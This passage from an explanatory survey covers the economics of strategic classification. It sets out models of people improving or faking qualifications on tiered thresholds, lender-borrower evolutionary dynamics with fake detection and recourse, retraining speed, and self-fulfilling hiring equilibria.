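| 5 | below 2.75 | nobody | 2.75 to 5 |
| 6.5 | below 5.07 | 5.07 to 5.78 | 5.78 to 6.5 |
| 8 | below 6.57 | 6.57 to 8 | nobody |

At a threshold of 5, someone on the upper level loses one point of qualification each round, a fifth of her total, and replacing it costs her 0.8. The reward for being on the level is 1, so she has 0.2 left over and wants to stay. For someone who starts at 2.75, these later surpluses just cover the cost of getting there. Nobody fakes, because anyone who finds reaching the level worthwhile plans to stay, and for someone who stays, honest points cost less than faked ones.

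At 6.5, replacing the lost points honestly costs 1.04 a round, which is more than the reward for that level, so nobody stays there for long. A person who improves to 6.5 starts the next round at 5.2. She can then fake her way back up once at a cost of 0.91, for a net gain of 0.09, which is worth 0.072 in the current round after discounting. Honest effort costs 0.1 more per point than faking, so it is worthwhile only for people less than 0.72 points short of 6.5. People further away fake for a single round, and those further still do nothing.

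At 8, even the honest climber has dropped so far by the next round that staying up would take more effort than it is worth. Her honest work saves her no effort later, so she may as well have faked. With these numbers, the behavior changes from one pattern to the next at about 6.03 and 7.14.

In the middle range, the people closest to the threshold improve and those further away fake. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh found the opposite among people near acceptance, but in their model improving and faking each took a fixed amount of effort, whatever the distance. Here, the extra effort that improving takes compared with faking grows with distance from the threshold.

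Honest effort in the middle range seldom lasts. Huang and colleagues point out that above a certain threshold, people's qualifications fall to zero in the long run, even if they improve at first. With the numbers in the table, this happens at every threshold above about 6.06, which covers nearly all of the middle range. A designer who tests a rule for only a round or two could see honest effort and wrongly conclude that it will continue.

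Better retention raises the limits on honest effort without bound. Greater patience doesn't, because even someone who values the future as much as the present won't put more effort into maintaining her qualification than the level's reward is worth. With the numbers in the table, maintenance takes more effort than the reward is worth once the threshold passes 6.25.

### Why a low threshold also invites cheating

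A leg-up moves all three ranges up by δ/(1 − γ). Someone on the upper level who makes no effort settles at this qualification, because there she loses as much each round as the leg-up gives her. If δ is 1 and γ is 0.8, she settles at 5, and the range in which people either improve or do nothing begins there.

When the threshold is below 5, people cheat. Suppose the threshold is 4 and the reward is 2. Someone at 3.9 fakes the missing 0.1 and gets the leg-up, which puts her at 4.12 in the next round, and she never needs to make an effort again. Someone at 2 improves to 3.75 and fakes the last 0.25, because 3.75 is exactly enough for the leg-up to bring her to 4 by the next test. Improvement's only advantage over faking is that it saves effort later, and here the leg-up saves that effort anyway.

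This kind of cheating does limited harm because the bank wrongly accepts the borrower for only one round. After that, she is qualified and her qualification rises toward 5. A bank that cares about repayment might tolerate this, but an institution that certifies surgeons or pilots probably could not.

### How high people can climb

With more levels, the rewards add up and a designer can ask for more than a single threshold allows. But without a leg-up there is still a ceiling. Suppose Ana keeps her qualification at a high top threshold M. She could let it slip and maintain γM instead, which would save her c_I(1 − γ)²M every round. She would pay for this only gradually, since she drops at most one level per round and so loses at most b in the first round, 2b in the second and so on. Comparing the discounted totals, Huang and colleagues prove that no ladder can hold people at a target of

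M ≥ b / ((1 − β)(1 − γ)² c_I)

or higher. With b = 1, c_I = 0.8 and β = γ = 0.8, this is about 156 points. Raising patience to 0.9 doubles the figure, while raising retention to 0.9 quadruples it. A teacher or employer who wants higher standards therefore gains more from helping people retain their skills than from making them more patient. The formula gives an upper limit, though, and the highest workable ladder may be much lower.

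The leg-up can remove the ceiling altogether. Huang and colleagues set the threshold for level l at

μ_l = δ(l − 1) / (1 − γ),

the qualification at which someone on level l settles without effort. With δ = 0.2 and γ = 0.8, the thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Ana improves by one point to reach a new level, and the leg-up then holds her there for free. If the gaps were wider, she would have to keep spending just to maintain her position. If they were narrower, she could cheat her way to a level and let the leg-up bring her qualification up to the standard afterward.

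The ladder works only if each promotion is worth the climb. A promotion costs Ana c_I · δ/(1 − γ) once and brings her b in every later round, which is worth b/(1 − β) in total. Her reward must therefore satisfy

b ≥ c_I · δ · (1 − β)/(1 − γ).

If b is smaller, no ladder can bring everyone to the top honestly, whatever the target. People would climb only if the gaps were narrower, which would encourage cheating.

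In Ana's example, b must be at least 0.16, and a target of 10 points takes ten promotions. If the leg-up were 0.5, four promotions would be enough, but b would have to be at least 0.4. In both cases, the reward at the top level must be at least 1.6 a round. A stronger leg-up therefore shortens the ladder but doesn't lower the minimum reward at the top.

Huang and colleagues also need faking to cost somewhat more than the basic condition requires. With β = γ = 0.8, their proof works if a faked point costs at least 48% as much as an honest one, while the basic condition requires only 36%. They give an example between those figures, with five levels and a leg-up of 0.8, in which an honest point costs 1 and a faked point costs 0.365. A person who starts with no qualification cheats her way to the top in four rounds. For the next five rounds she keeps dropping a level and cheating her way back,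 while the leg-up raises her real qualification. She then makes one honest effort and stays at the top for good. She ends up as qualified as the designer hoped, but her level overstated her qualification in the earlier rounds.

The claim that people can reach any height assumes that the leg-up keeps growing with every level. Huang and colleagues also consider a leg-up that levels off. If nobody can gain more than 1 point a round and γ is 0.8, the leg-up can hold people no higher than 5, however many levels the designer adds. This case seems more realistic, since a teacher can give a student only so much attention. If the leg-up instead keeps growing but ever more slowly, for example with the square root of the level, the ladder can continue indefinitely with smaller and smaller steps.

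### Simulated borrowers

Huang and colleagues simulated a credit ladder. They drew borrowers' starting qualifications from the distribution of FICO scores, rescaled to 0 to 10, and the model generated everything the borrowers did afterward. A computer search chose the number of levels (from two to eight), the thresholds and the reward to suit a designer who values correct decisions and high qualifications and dislikes giving rewards. Patience and retention were both 0.8, and the leg-up was 0.01.

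| c_I | c_M | Net cost of an honest point | Levels | Reward b | Top threshold | Designer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.288 | 6 | 1.80 | 10.76 | 630.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.54 | 7 | 2.51 | 11.92 | 629.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.288 | 2 | 4.48 | 11.98 | 628.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.54 | 8 | 0.63 | 7.98 | 107.9 |

In the first three cases, someone who starts at the bottom with no qualification improves honestly to the top. In the last case, where the condition rules out improvement, she climbs to level 5 and stops there with almost no real qualification. The case with costs of 0.8 and 0.4 needs only one very large reward. By the two-level formulas, a reward of 4.48 is enough for even a person with no qualification to improve to any threshold up to about 15.6.

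The designer does almost equally well in the first three cases, mainly because rewards cost her so little. A reward of 1.80 per level costs her about 0.11 a round for a person on level 6, while every point of that person's qualification earns her 5. When improvement takes more effort or faking takes less, she can compensate by raising the reward, which would be much harder for an employer who pays in salaries.

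Huang and colleagues also compared their ladder, which lets people stay on a level, with one on which everyone who fails to move up must move down. When a faked point cost between about 0.3 and 0.4, the option to stay eliminated cheating that was otherwise universal. Above 0.5, the two ladders performed alike. Even where the difference in cheating was greatest, the designer's utility was only about 2% higher with the option (783 compared with 769). That utility puts little weight on honesty itself, because correct decisions can add at most 20 to the total.

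A leg-up plausibly lowers the share of effort that is honest, but the simulated percentages may not be reliable. In simulations with costs of 1.0 and 0.5, about 40% of people's effort was honest in the long run without a leg-up, 15% to 25% with a leg-up of 0.1 to 0.3, and even less at 0.5, where people could nearly hold their level without effort. But the same simulations include rounds of pure improvement at retentions of 0.4 and 0.5, where Huang and colleagues' own proof rules out any improvement. Perhaps the program counted rounds without any effort as honest.

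### When the designer misjudges people

So far the designer has known everyone's costs, patience and retention exactly. Huang and colleagues tested what happens when she gets one of these wrong, using the case with costs of 0.8 and 0.7. She designs the best ladder for the values she assumes, and people with the true values then respond to it. The table gives the loss in her utility, with the share of effort that goes to gaming in parentheses.

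| What the designer misjudges | 30% too low | 10% too low | 10% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention γ | 0.2% (0%) | 0.4% (0%) | 82.4% (100%) |
| Patience β | 0.1% (0%) | 0.0% (0%) | 32.8% (28%) |
| Cost of improvement c_I | 15.2% (99%) | 1.3% (0%) | 0.0% (0%) |
| Cost of faking c_M | 0.1% (0%) | 0.0% (0%) | 2.6% (0%) |
| Leg-up δ | 0.0% (0%) | 0.0% (0%) | 0.0% (0%) |

If the designer overestimates retention by 10%, she loses 82% of her utility and everyone ends up gaming the test. The effect is so large because she believes retention is 0.88 and expects people to lose 12% of their qualification each round, when they actually lose 20%. She therefore underestimates by 40% the effort needed to maintain a qualification, and sets thresholds too high for people to meet honestly.

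Huang and colleagues advise designers to be cautious and assume that people forget more, care less about the future and find improvement harder than the evidence suggests. Caution costs almost nothing in the simulation, partly because the designer can raise the rewards cheaply. The advice is still sensible where rewards are expensive, but following it would cost more. The results for the leg-up are zeros because, at 0.01 a level, it is so small that a 30% error in it hardly matters. We therefore can't tell from this test whether a ladder that relies on a strong leg-up would still work with the same error.

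### A cheat and an honest climber compared

In practice, a test can give the wrong result for a person even when its designer knows the population well. In a version of their model with no leg-up, Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, make the outcome of each test random. The algorithm estimates the probability that a person meets the standard, and the closer that estimate is to 50%, the more likely the algorithm is to leave her where she is. At an estimate of 90%, she has a 58% chance of moving up, a 36% chance of staying and a 6% chance of moving down.

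Huang and colleagues compare a person who never fakes with a person who never improves. Both consider only the current round's reward when choosing their effort. The cheat's qualification declines toward zero, so he has to fake the whole distance to the threshold every time, and the higher he climbs, the more effort this takes. The honest climber only has to replace the qualification she has lost since the last round. They prove that, on a ladder with suitable steps, she spends most of her time near the top, while he spends most of his near the highest level still worth faking from zero.

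She also has the higher average utility if the steps are small enough, faking isn't too much easier than improving, and the rewards aren't too large. Large rewards help the cheat because they make it worthwhile for him to fake at higher levels.

In the simulations, the honest climber reached higher levels than the cheat once the ladder had more than a handful of levels, though the exact number depended on how the algorithm handled uncertain cases. The settings favored honest effort, since an honest point cost 0.80, a faked one cost 0.75, and people kept 90% of their qualification each round. Under the condition (1 − βγ)c_I < c_M, anyone with patience β above 0.07 could have had reason to improve.

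When people improved in fewer than about 10% of rounds and faked in the rest, the algorithm's decisions were less accurate than when people only faked, because the occasional improvement gave them enough real qualification to reach higher levels and cheat there as well. Once they improved in more than about 40% of rounds, they spent most of their time at the top level.

The comparison shows that honesty gives better results in the long run, but that isn't enough to make people choose it. A person who considers only the current round will still fake if she can, as Ana did in the one-round game. Huang and colleagues therefore also trained a learning algorithm to find the best long-run plan for someone who could mix improvement and faking. With many small steps, the plan contained more improvement than faking. But the decision-maker's accuracy generally fell as the number of levels rose, because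 people on neighboring levels are harder to tell apart.

The warning that narrow gaps encourage cheating conflicts with this preference for small steps only when promotion itself makes people better, because a cheat can then wait for this leg-up to qualify him. Without the leg-up, he gains nothing by waiting. A designer who wants to use small steps should therefore first find out how much promotion improves people.

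### Different people on the same ladder

Huang and colleagues count a ladder as successful only if it brings everyone to the top, however low their starting qualification. But they assume that effort is equally hard for everyone, and they acknowledge that a ladder may disadvantage groups for whom it is harder. Their test of the designer's mistakes suggests how serious this could be. When she underestimates the difficulty of improvement by 30%, improvement is about 43% harder for real people than she assumed, and nearly all of their effort goes into gaming. A group with less free time or worse schools could easily face a difference of that size. The designer would then see that group cheat more, even though its members differ only in how hard it is for them to improve.

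Costs may also change as people climb. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026) criticize the usual assumption that the cost of manipulation is fixed, because an algorithm's past decisions affect it. On a ladder, someone who has cheated to get one promotion may find it easier to cheat for the next. With β = γ = 0.8 and an improvement cost of 0.8 per point, honesty becomes impossible to induce once the cost of faking drops below 0.288, whether it drops because people gain experience or because new tools make faking easier for everyone.

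Faked points might also last, as a forged diploma does. If a share φ of them survived to the next round, a faked point would have a net cost of (1 − βφ)c_M, by the same reasoning as for honest points. With costs of 0.8 for honest effort and 0.7 for faking, faking has the lower net cost once φ exceeds about 0.74. A ladder therefore works better for qualifications that each test examines afresh than for credentials that people can reuse.

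Finally, nobody in either model can leave. On the ladder with thresholds one point apart, ten promotions and a reward of 0.2 per level, each promotion takes Ana 0.8 in effort. She receives 0.2 in the first round, 0.4 in the second and so on, so she loses in each of the first three rounds and breaks even in the fourth. At the top she would receive 2 a round for no further effort. But with β at 0.8, the whole climb is worth only 0.89 to her at the start, and she would do better with any alternative that gives her more than about 0.18 a round. The designer could keep her by rewarding the first few promotions more, but Huang and colleagues' model adds the same reward at every level.

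## Lenders and borrowers who keep adapting to each other

Unlike the designer of a ladder, who sets its thresholds once, real lenders change their rules when loans go bad, and borrowers change their behavior when they see what worked for someone else. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, by Couto, Barsotti and Santos, models a market in which both sides keep adjusting and nobody plans ahead. When half of the borrowers are creditworthy, the market ends up in a state where lenders judge accurately but borrowers do badly. Couto and colleagues then test three changes: lenders who can detect faking, lenders who offer *recourse* (telling rejected people what to change to be accepted next time), and faster retraining. The work is entirely theoretical, and the payoffs are illustrative.

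### Strategies that spread when they pay

The model comes from evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to study how competing traits spread. People and firms in it tend to copy whatever is working for others like them rather than calculate a best response, so a strategy that earns more than the average becomes more common.

*Replicator dynamics* expresses this as an equation. If a population has two strategies and a share x of it uses the first, then

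dx/dt = x(1 − x) · (payoff of the first strategy − payoff of the second).

The population changes fastest when it is evenly split between strategies. It changes slowly when nearly everyone does the same thing, because there are few people either to copy or to persuade. A strategy that nobody uses can never appear. Payoffs depend on what the other side does, so a strategy can become less profitable as the other side reacts to it.

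The final state may depend on where the market began. A state's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points that lead to it. Couto and colleagues measure basins by running the equations from 8,000 evenly spaced starting points, so a basin of 30% means that 30% of those points lead to the state. That percentage isn't the probability that a real market would end up there, since real markets don't start at random.

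### Two kinds of lender, two kinds of borrower

Lenders are either moderate or strict. Good borrowers would repay a loan, and bad borrowers would default unless they improved first. A good borrower can apply as she is or *adapt*, which means working to raise her score further even though she already qualifies. A bad borrower can fake being a good one or improve.

In the main example, a lender gains 10 when a borrower repays and loses 50 when one defaults. A loan is worth b = 50 to any borrower. Faking costs a borrower 1, and adapting and improving each cost 5. Half of the borrowers are good. Each cell of the table gives the lender's decision, then the lender's payoff and the borrower's.

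| | Good, applies as she is | Good, adapts | Bad, fakes | Bad, improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate lender | accepts: 10, 50 | accepts: 10, 45 | accepts: −50, 49 | accepts: 10, 45 |
| Strict lender | rejects: 0, 0 | accepts: 10, 45 | rejects: 0, −1 | rejects: 0, −5 |

The moderate lender can't tell fakers from genuine borrowers. The strict lender sets a threshold high enough to reject fakers, but it also rejects good borrowers who haven't adapted and bad borrowers who have honestly improved. Couto and colleagues also considered a lender who accepts everybody, but dropped this case because such a lender never does better than a moderate one.

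Borrowers choose their strategy without knowing which kind of lender they will meet, and a rejected borrower can't go to another lender. The mix of good and bad borrowers is fixed, whereas *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) lets groups of users grow or shrink depending on how well the system serves them.

### Why strict lenders take over

Improvement dies out in this first version of the model, but only because of how the table is built. No lender treats an improver better than a faker, since the moderate lender accepts both and the strict lender rejects both. Improving also costs 4 more than faking, so faking spreads whatever the lenders do. If bad borrowers start out evenly split, fewer than 2% of them are still improving after one unit of the model's time. Because the table guarantees this result, it isn't evidence about whether real markets discourage honest effort.

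The model also leaves out the main advantage of improvement on a ladder, which is that it lasts. In the model, a borrower who improves is bad again in the next round, so retention is zero. Huang and colleagues' net cost of a point gained honestly, (1 − βγ)c_I, then equals c_I, and their condition too rules out improvement.

Once all the bad borrowers fake, a moderate lender loses 50 on each one, or 25 per applicant on average. A strict lender avoids this loss and gives up at most 5 per applicant by turning away good borrowers, so strict lenders take over. Good borrowers start to adapt when more than 10% of lenders are strict, because the risk of losing a loan worth 50 then outweighs the effort of 5.

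All 8,000 starting points lead to the same outcome, in which every lender is strict, every good borrower adapts, and every bad borrower fakes and gets nothing. The lenders' decisions are perfectly accurate, as they were when Ana's bank raised its threshold to 80, and good borrowers again bear the social cost.

Bad borrowers keep faking in vain because the main model doesn't let them do nothing. Couto and colleagues add that option in an appendix and conclude that bad borrowers would stop trying, which would not affect lenders or good borrowers. The payoffs support this, but they also show that strictness loses its advantage once nobody fakes, because a moderate lender correctly rejects bad borrowers who change nothing. The lenders then stay strict only because they have no incentive to become moderate. If more than 2% of them did, bad borrowers would benefit from faking again.

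### When lenders put up with faking

Moderate lenders can survive if lending to everyone is profitable despite the defaults. This requires the share of good borrowers to be greater than

loss / (loss + gain) = 50 / (50 + 10) ≈ 0.83.

Above that level, the market can also settle in a lenient state, where all lenders are moderate, good borrowers apply without adapting, and bad borrowers get loans by faking. No lender gains by becoming strict on its own, because it would lose the good borrowers, who have had no reason to adapt.

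The strict state also remains stable, so the starting point determines whether lenders and borrowers end up there or in the lenient state. With 85% good borrowers, 15% of starting points lead to the lenient state. That share rises to 30% if the gain from a repaid loan increases from 10 to 20.

Lenders still prefer the strict state. With 85% good borrowers and a gain of 10, they earn 8.5 per applicant when everyone is strict and 1 when everyone is moderate. Good borrowers prefer the lenient state, since they get the loan without extra effort. In the model, bad borrowers do nearly as well, with 49 each, because the loan counts as worth 50 even to someone who defaults on it. If the later harm from default, D, were greater than 49, bad borrowers would be better off without the loan.

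### Lenders who can spot a fake

Couto and colleagues next suppose that moderate lenders detect every fake. Moderate lenders then make no mistakes, while strict lenders still turn away people who would repay, so being strict no longer has an advantage. Good borrowers stop adapting once strict lenders fall below 10% of the market. Bad borrowers improve once more than 8% of lenders are moderate, because those lenders reward improvement but not faking.

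From 96% of starting points, the market ends up with moderate lenders, good borrowers who apply as they are, and bad borrowers who improve. The exceptions probably start with very few moderate lenders. If all good borrowers adapt and all bad borrowers fake, both kinds of lender make the same decisions, and the market can stay in that state.

Couto and colleagues acknowledge that perfect detection is a strong assumption. Under their payoffs, much weaker detection might be enough to sustain the good state once the market is in it. Suppose moderate lenders catch a share d of fakers and reject them. If all lenders are moderate, faking is worth 50(1 − d) − 1 and improving is worth 45, so improving is better when d is above 8%. The threshold is low because the loan is worth 50 and improving costs only 4 more than faking.

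Reaching the moderate state is harder than staying in it. If all lenders are strict, all good borrowers adapt and all bad borrowers fake, a lender that becomes moderate gains no extra good customers and loses money on every fake it misses. The strict state is therefore stable as long as detection is imperfect. Better detection could protect a market that already rewards improvement and still leave a strict market unchanged.

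### Telling rejected borrowers what to change

Recourse is the alternative when moderate lenders can't detect faking. With recourse, strict lenders tell rejected borrowers what to change and accept bad borrowers who really improve, but still reject fakers. This changes only one cell in the table. When a strict lender faces an improver, the lender gets 10 instead of 0, and the improver gets 45 instead of −5.

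Improving now guarantees a loan from any lender, while faking works only with moderate lenders. Bad borrowers do better by improving whenever more than 8% of lenders are strict. From most starting points, all the bad borrowers end up improving and all the good ones adapting. Both kinds of lender then accept everybody and earn the same, so neither displaces the other. When each population starts evenly split, about 65% of lenders end up strict.

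Other starting points lead to endless cycles. In one example, 85% of lenders are moderate at the start, half of the good borrowers apply as they are, and 10% of the bad borrowers fake. Good borrowers soon stop adapting altogether, and the other two groups go round in a loop:

- When fewer than 8% of lenders are strict, faking pays better than improving, so it spreads.
- When more than 20% of bad borrowers fake, moderate lenders lose more on them than they earn from the good borrowers whom strict lenders turn away, so lenders become stricter.
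- The extra strict lenders make improving worthwhile again, and faking declines.
- With less faking about, strict lenders lose out by rejecting good borrowers, and lenders become moderate again.

Hofbauer found closed loops of this kind in a related game between two populations and compared them to the cycles of predators and prey. The market circles around a center without ever settling there. Couto and colleagues' formula puts the share of moderate lenders at the center at

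(b + c_M − c_I) / b = (50 + 1 − 5) / 50 = 0.92,

and the share of bad borrowers who fake at

(gain · share good) / (loss · share bad) = (10 · 0.5) / (50 · 0.5) = 0.2.

When 8% of lenders are strict, a good borrower who applies without adapting loses an average of 4 from rejections, less than the 5 she would lose by adapting.

The share of bad borrowers who fake at the center doesn't depend on the cost of faking. If that cost rose from 1 to 3, the share would stay at 20%, but only 4% of lenders would need to be strict instead of 8%. A larger gain from repaid loans does increase faking, because lenders can then tolerate more of it. The share who fake would be 4% with a gain of 2, compared with 20% with a gain of 10.

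Couto and colleagues consider the cycles more favorable than the settled state with recourse, mainly because good borrowers don't have to adapt, but this doesn't match the payoffs in their model. The table shows each side's long-run payoff when half of the borrowers are good. For the cycles, the average payoff over a complete loop equals the payoff at the center.

| Long-run state | Lender, per applicant | Good borrower | Bad borrower |
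|---|---|---|---|
| No detection or recourse | 5 | 45 | −1 |
| Perfect detection | 10 | 50 | 45 |
| Recourse, settled | 10 | 45 | 45 |
| Recourse, cycling | 4 | 46 | 45 |

Compared with the market that has neither detection nor recourse, settled recourse doubles lenders' earnings and leaves bad borrowers much better off and good borrowers no worse off. In the cycles, good borrowers get one unit more than in the settled state, but lenders earn less than they did without recourse. These figures exclude lenders' costs of giving advice and checking applications.

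The result could also change if people who improved stayed good borrowers, because the share of good borrowers would then grow each round. Once that share passed 83%, the lenient state would become stable, and lenders might start to tolerate faking by the remaining bad borrowers.

### Advice that stops working

The recourse scenario depends on advice that leads to real improvement and never goes out of date. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) shows how advice can defeat itself. In its example, a company screening software engineers finds that good candidates tend to have a master's degree or be very active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The company could advise rejected applicants to get the degree or to post code more regularly.

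Applicants can use software to post code automatically every day. If many of them do, activity on the site stops indicating skill, and the retrained algorithm may ignore it and again reject people who followed the advice. The degree is safer advice because studying for it teaches people software engineering. König and colleagues conclude that recourse should recommend changes only to the causes of a qualification, not to features that merely reflect it. This is hard for a lender, which would have to know what makes people able to repay as well as what predicts repayment.

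Even accurate advice can help people cheat. Barsotti and Santos (2026), in *The impact of transparency and imitation over complex networks in strategic classification*, simulated 1,000 people who adapted once to a single lender's threshold. When people acted independently, precise information about the threshold produced more false acceptances than vague information, because people who had it knew how much they had to fake.

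The result changed when people also copied the average behavior of their acquaintances. In well-connected networks, making the information slightly vaguer increased false acceptances. With precise information, people with low scores who copied the average change still fell short of the threshold. With slightly vaguer information, some people overestimated the threshold and aimed well above it, so copying the average change more often got unqualified people accepted. The benefit of keeping a rule vague therefore depends on how much applicants copy each other. Barsotti and Santos find that effective detection is crucial to limiting these risks, and Couto and colleagues assume that strict lenders have it.

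### Why faster retraining can hurt lenders

Couto and colleagues find that lenders can do worse by updating their algorithms more often when the strict and lenient states are both stable. The speed of updating doesn't change which states are stable, but it affects which one the market reaches. They set the gain from a repaid loan at 20 and the share of good borrowers at 85%, with no detection or recourse. When lenders adapt at the same speed as borrowers, 30% of starting points lead to the lenient state. When lenders adapt five times as fast, 52% do.

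Suppose that at the start 70% of lenders are moderate, half of the good borrowers apply as they are, and half of the bad borrowers fake. Moderate lenders do better at first because strict lenders are losing many good customers. Good borrowers also do better by adapting, because 30% of lenders would otherwise reject them.

If both sides adapt at the same speed, the share of moderate lenders rises to just under 80% and then falls. By then, so many good borrowers have adapted that strict lenders lose little business, while moderate lenders lose money on more and more fakers, so the market becomes strict. If lenders adapt five times as fast as borrowers, strict lenders fall below 10% before most good borrowers have adapted. Good borrowers then have no reason to adapt, and any lender who became strict would lose them, so the market becomes lenient.

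Lenders who adapt slowly get the strict state they prefer because borrowers have time to adjust to them. In this example, lenders earn 17 per applicant in the strict state and 9.5 in the lenient one. If they adapted extremely slowly, the market would become lenient only if more than 90% of lenders were moderate at the start. Fast lenders pursue the profit available from today's borrowers and end up in the less profitable lenient state. Averaged over all starting points, a fivefold increase in speed reduces lenders' earnings modestly, from about 14.8 to 13.1 per applicant.

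Couto and colleagues find a similar effect with recourse. They also suggest, less convincingly, that higher interest rates wouldn't necessarily benefit lenders, because a larger gain from each loan makes the lenient state more likely too. Lenders with a gain of 20 earn 9.5 even in the lenient state, more than the 8.5 they would earn in the strict state with a gain of 10. Higher rates would make lenders worse off only if they drove borrowers away or caused more defaults, and the model includes neither effect.

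Biologists have described a similar advantage for the slower side. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, found that when two species benefit from cooperating, the one that evolves more slowly is likely to get a disproportionate share of the benefits. Lenders and good borrowers are in a comparable position, because both want the loan to go ahead but each would like the other to bear the cost of making that possible.

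The advantage isn't universal. Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, explain that with different payoffs the faster species has the larger basin. They also show that basins matter less over very long periods if rare mutations occasionally tip the populations from one stable state to the other. The starting point eventually stops mattering, and in their cooperative games a shorter generation time gives neither side a long-run advantage. In lending, the equivalent of a mutation would be a bank occasionally trying an unfashionable rule. If such experiments can tip the whole market, the speed of retraining may matter less in the long run than the jump from 30% to 52% suggests.

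### When it pays to follow

In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) view speed more favorably. They find cases in which both sides are better off when the decision-maker updates faster than the agents.

In most Stackelberg models of these decisions, the decision-maker leads and the agents respond. Zrnic and colleagues show that the side that updates more slowly becomes the leader. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers learn to get past it. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers have to consider how the filter will react to each new batch. The spammers are then the leaders, even though the platform has far more computing power.

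In one example, a decision-maker predicts an outcome by multiplying a feature by a weight. In the simplest version, the most accurate weight is 1 when no one manipulates the feature. If all agents inflate the feature by an amount m, the most accurate weight falls to 1/(1 + m²), and the inflation raises the average prediction by m/(1 + m²). If agents can inflate the feature by up to 2, then once the weight has adjusted, inflating it by the full 2 raises the average prediction by 0.4, less than the 0.5 they would gain by inflating it by 1.

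| | Slow decision-maker | Fast decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of inflation | 2 | 1 |
| Weight on the feature | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Agents' gain in predicted outcome | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Prediction loss beyond unavoidable noise | 0.40 | 0.25 |

When the weight stays fixed for a long time, agents inflate the feature as much as they can. The decision-maker expects this and gives the feature little weight. When the decision-maker adjusts the weight quickly, agents learn that inflating the feature by more than 1 lowers the weight so much that they lose overall. They manipulate less, the feature remains more informative, and both sides gain.

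The example depends on the decision-maker being unable to subtract a constant from every prediction. Everyone inflates the feature by the same amount, so subtracting a constant would cancel the manipulation completely, and the order of play would no longer matter. For logistic regression, a standard classification method, Zrnic and colleagues also prove that neither side does worse when agents lead, assuming only unqualified agents manipulate. In their simulations, both sides clearly gained from agents leading when 10% or 50% of agents were qualified and the unqualified agents could manipulate a lot. When 90% were qualified, or when unqualified agents could manipulate only a little, the order made no difference in the long run.

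In both models, being slow amounts to leading. Couto and colleagues' lenders benefit from leading because good borrowers learn to meet a strict standard that doesn't move, whereas the decision-maker in Zrnic and colleagues' model benefits from following because its quick reaction restrains manipulation. The results also apply to different populations. In Couto and colleagues' example, speed matters only when more than 71% of borrowers are good, since otherwise the strict state is the only stable one. Zrnic and colleagues find the largest benefits when qualified people are scarcer.

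Couto and colleagues suggest that the discrepancy may arise because they model many lenders and Zrnic and colleagues model one decision-maker. How agents behave probably matters at least as much. Zrnic and colleagues treat the agents as a group that chooses its total amount of manipulation and learns how the algorithm reacts to it. A single borrower among thousands hardly changes the weight when she inflates her feature a little more, and she keeps the benefit, so she has no reason to hold back.

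People sometimes coordinate well enough to lead. Zrnic and colleagues cite research on Uber drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to react to the apparent shortage, and returned when fares had risen. Loan applicants rarely know each other and apply at different times, so for credit it is more realistic to assume, as Couto and colleagues do, that each strategy must benefit the individual who uses it.

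Neither result shows whether retraining faster would encourage improvement. Zrnic and colleagues keep everyone's true outcome fixed, and improvement always dies out in the version of Couto and colleagues' model that produced the jump to 52%. With recourse, faster lenders make both the cycles and the lenient state more common, but the average amount of faking within the cycles stays the same.

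## Hiring and self-fulfilling expectations about who is qualified

In the models so far, people failed to improve because faking took less effort or because the reward came too late. People may also fail to improve when nobody cheats and the reward is immediate. They have a reason to qualify for a job only if employers treat qualified applicants better than unqualified ones. Employers who expect few qualified applicants may set a rule under which qualifying hardly makes a difference.

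### An expectation that comes true

*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) uses this idea to show how discrimination can persist between groups of equal ability. In the model, workers first decide whether to become qualified for the better of two jobs, for example by working hard at school, which is more difficult for some than for others. An employer then sees each worker's group and an imperfect test result, and decides who gets the better job. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) extends the model to algorithms that use any number of features.

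In both models, a worker becomes qualified if

b(TPR − FPR) > C_I,

where b is the benefit of acceptance and C_I is her cost of becoming qualified. The true positive rate, TPR, is the chance that the employer accepts a qualified person, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the chance that it accepts an unqualified one. Only the gap between them matters. An employer who accepts everybody gives people as little reason to qualify as one who accepts nobody.

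Suppose b is 10 and workers' costs of qualifying are spread evenly from 0 to 10. If the gap is 0.3, qualifying is worth 3, so the 30% of workers whose costs are below 3 qualify. If the gap is 0.1, only 10% do. The following test, based on an example from Coate and Loury, can produce either gap.

| | Fails | Unclear result | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified worker | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Unqualified worker | 30% | 70% | 0% |

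The employer's only real decision is whether to hire workers whose results are unclear. If it hires them, every qualified worker gets the job and so do 70% of the unqualified, a gap of 0.3. If it rejects them, 10% of the qualified get the job and none of the unqualified do, a gap of 0.1.

Suppose the employer gains 3 from a qualified worker and loses 1 on an unqualified one. When 30 workers in 100 are qualified, 27 qualified and 49 unqualified people have unclear results, so hiring them all earns 81 and loses 49, a net gain of 32. When only 10 in 100 are qualified, hiring everyone with an unclear result earns 27 and loses 63, a net loss of 36. Each hiring rule therefore leads to the share of qualified workers at which that rule is the more profitable one.

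Liu and colleagues alternate the two responses, so the employer updates its rule for the current population and the next workers respond to the new rule. In this example, the dividing line is a qualified share of about 21%. If 25% of workers are qualified at the start, the employer is lenient and the share rises to 30%, but if 15% are, the employer is strict and the share falls to 10%. Both end states are stable, because a small disturbance doesn't move the population across the line. Other tests and costs can produce more stable states, and if no test result proves that a worker is qualified, the expectation that nobody is qualified is also self-fulfilling.

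| | Lenient state | Strict state |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who qualify | 30% | 10% |
| Employer's gain per applicant | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Average worker's net gain | 7.45 | 0.05 |

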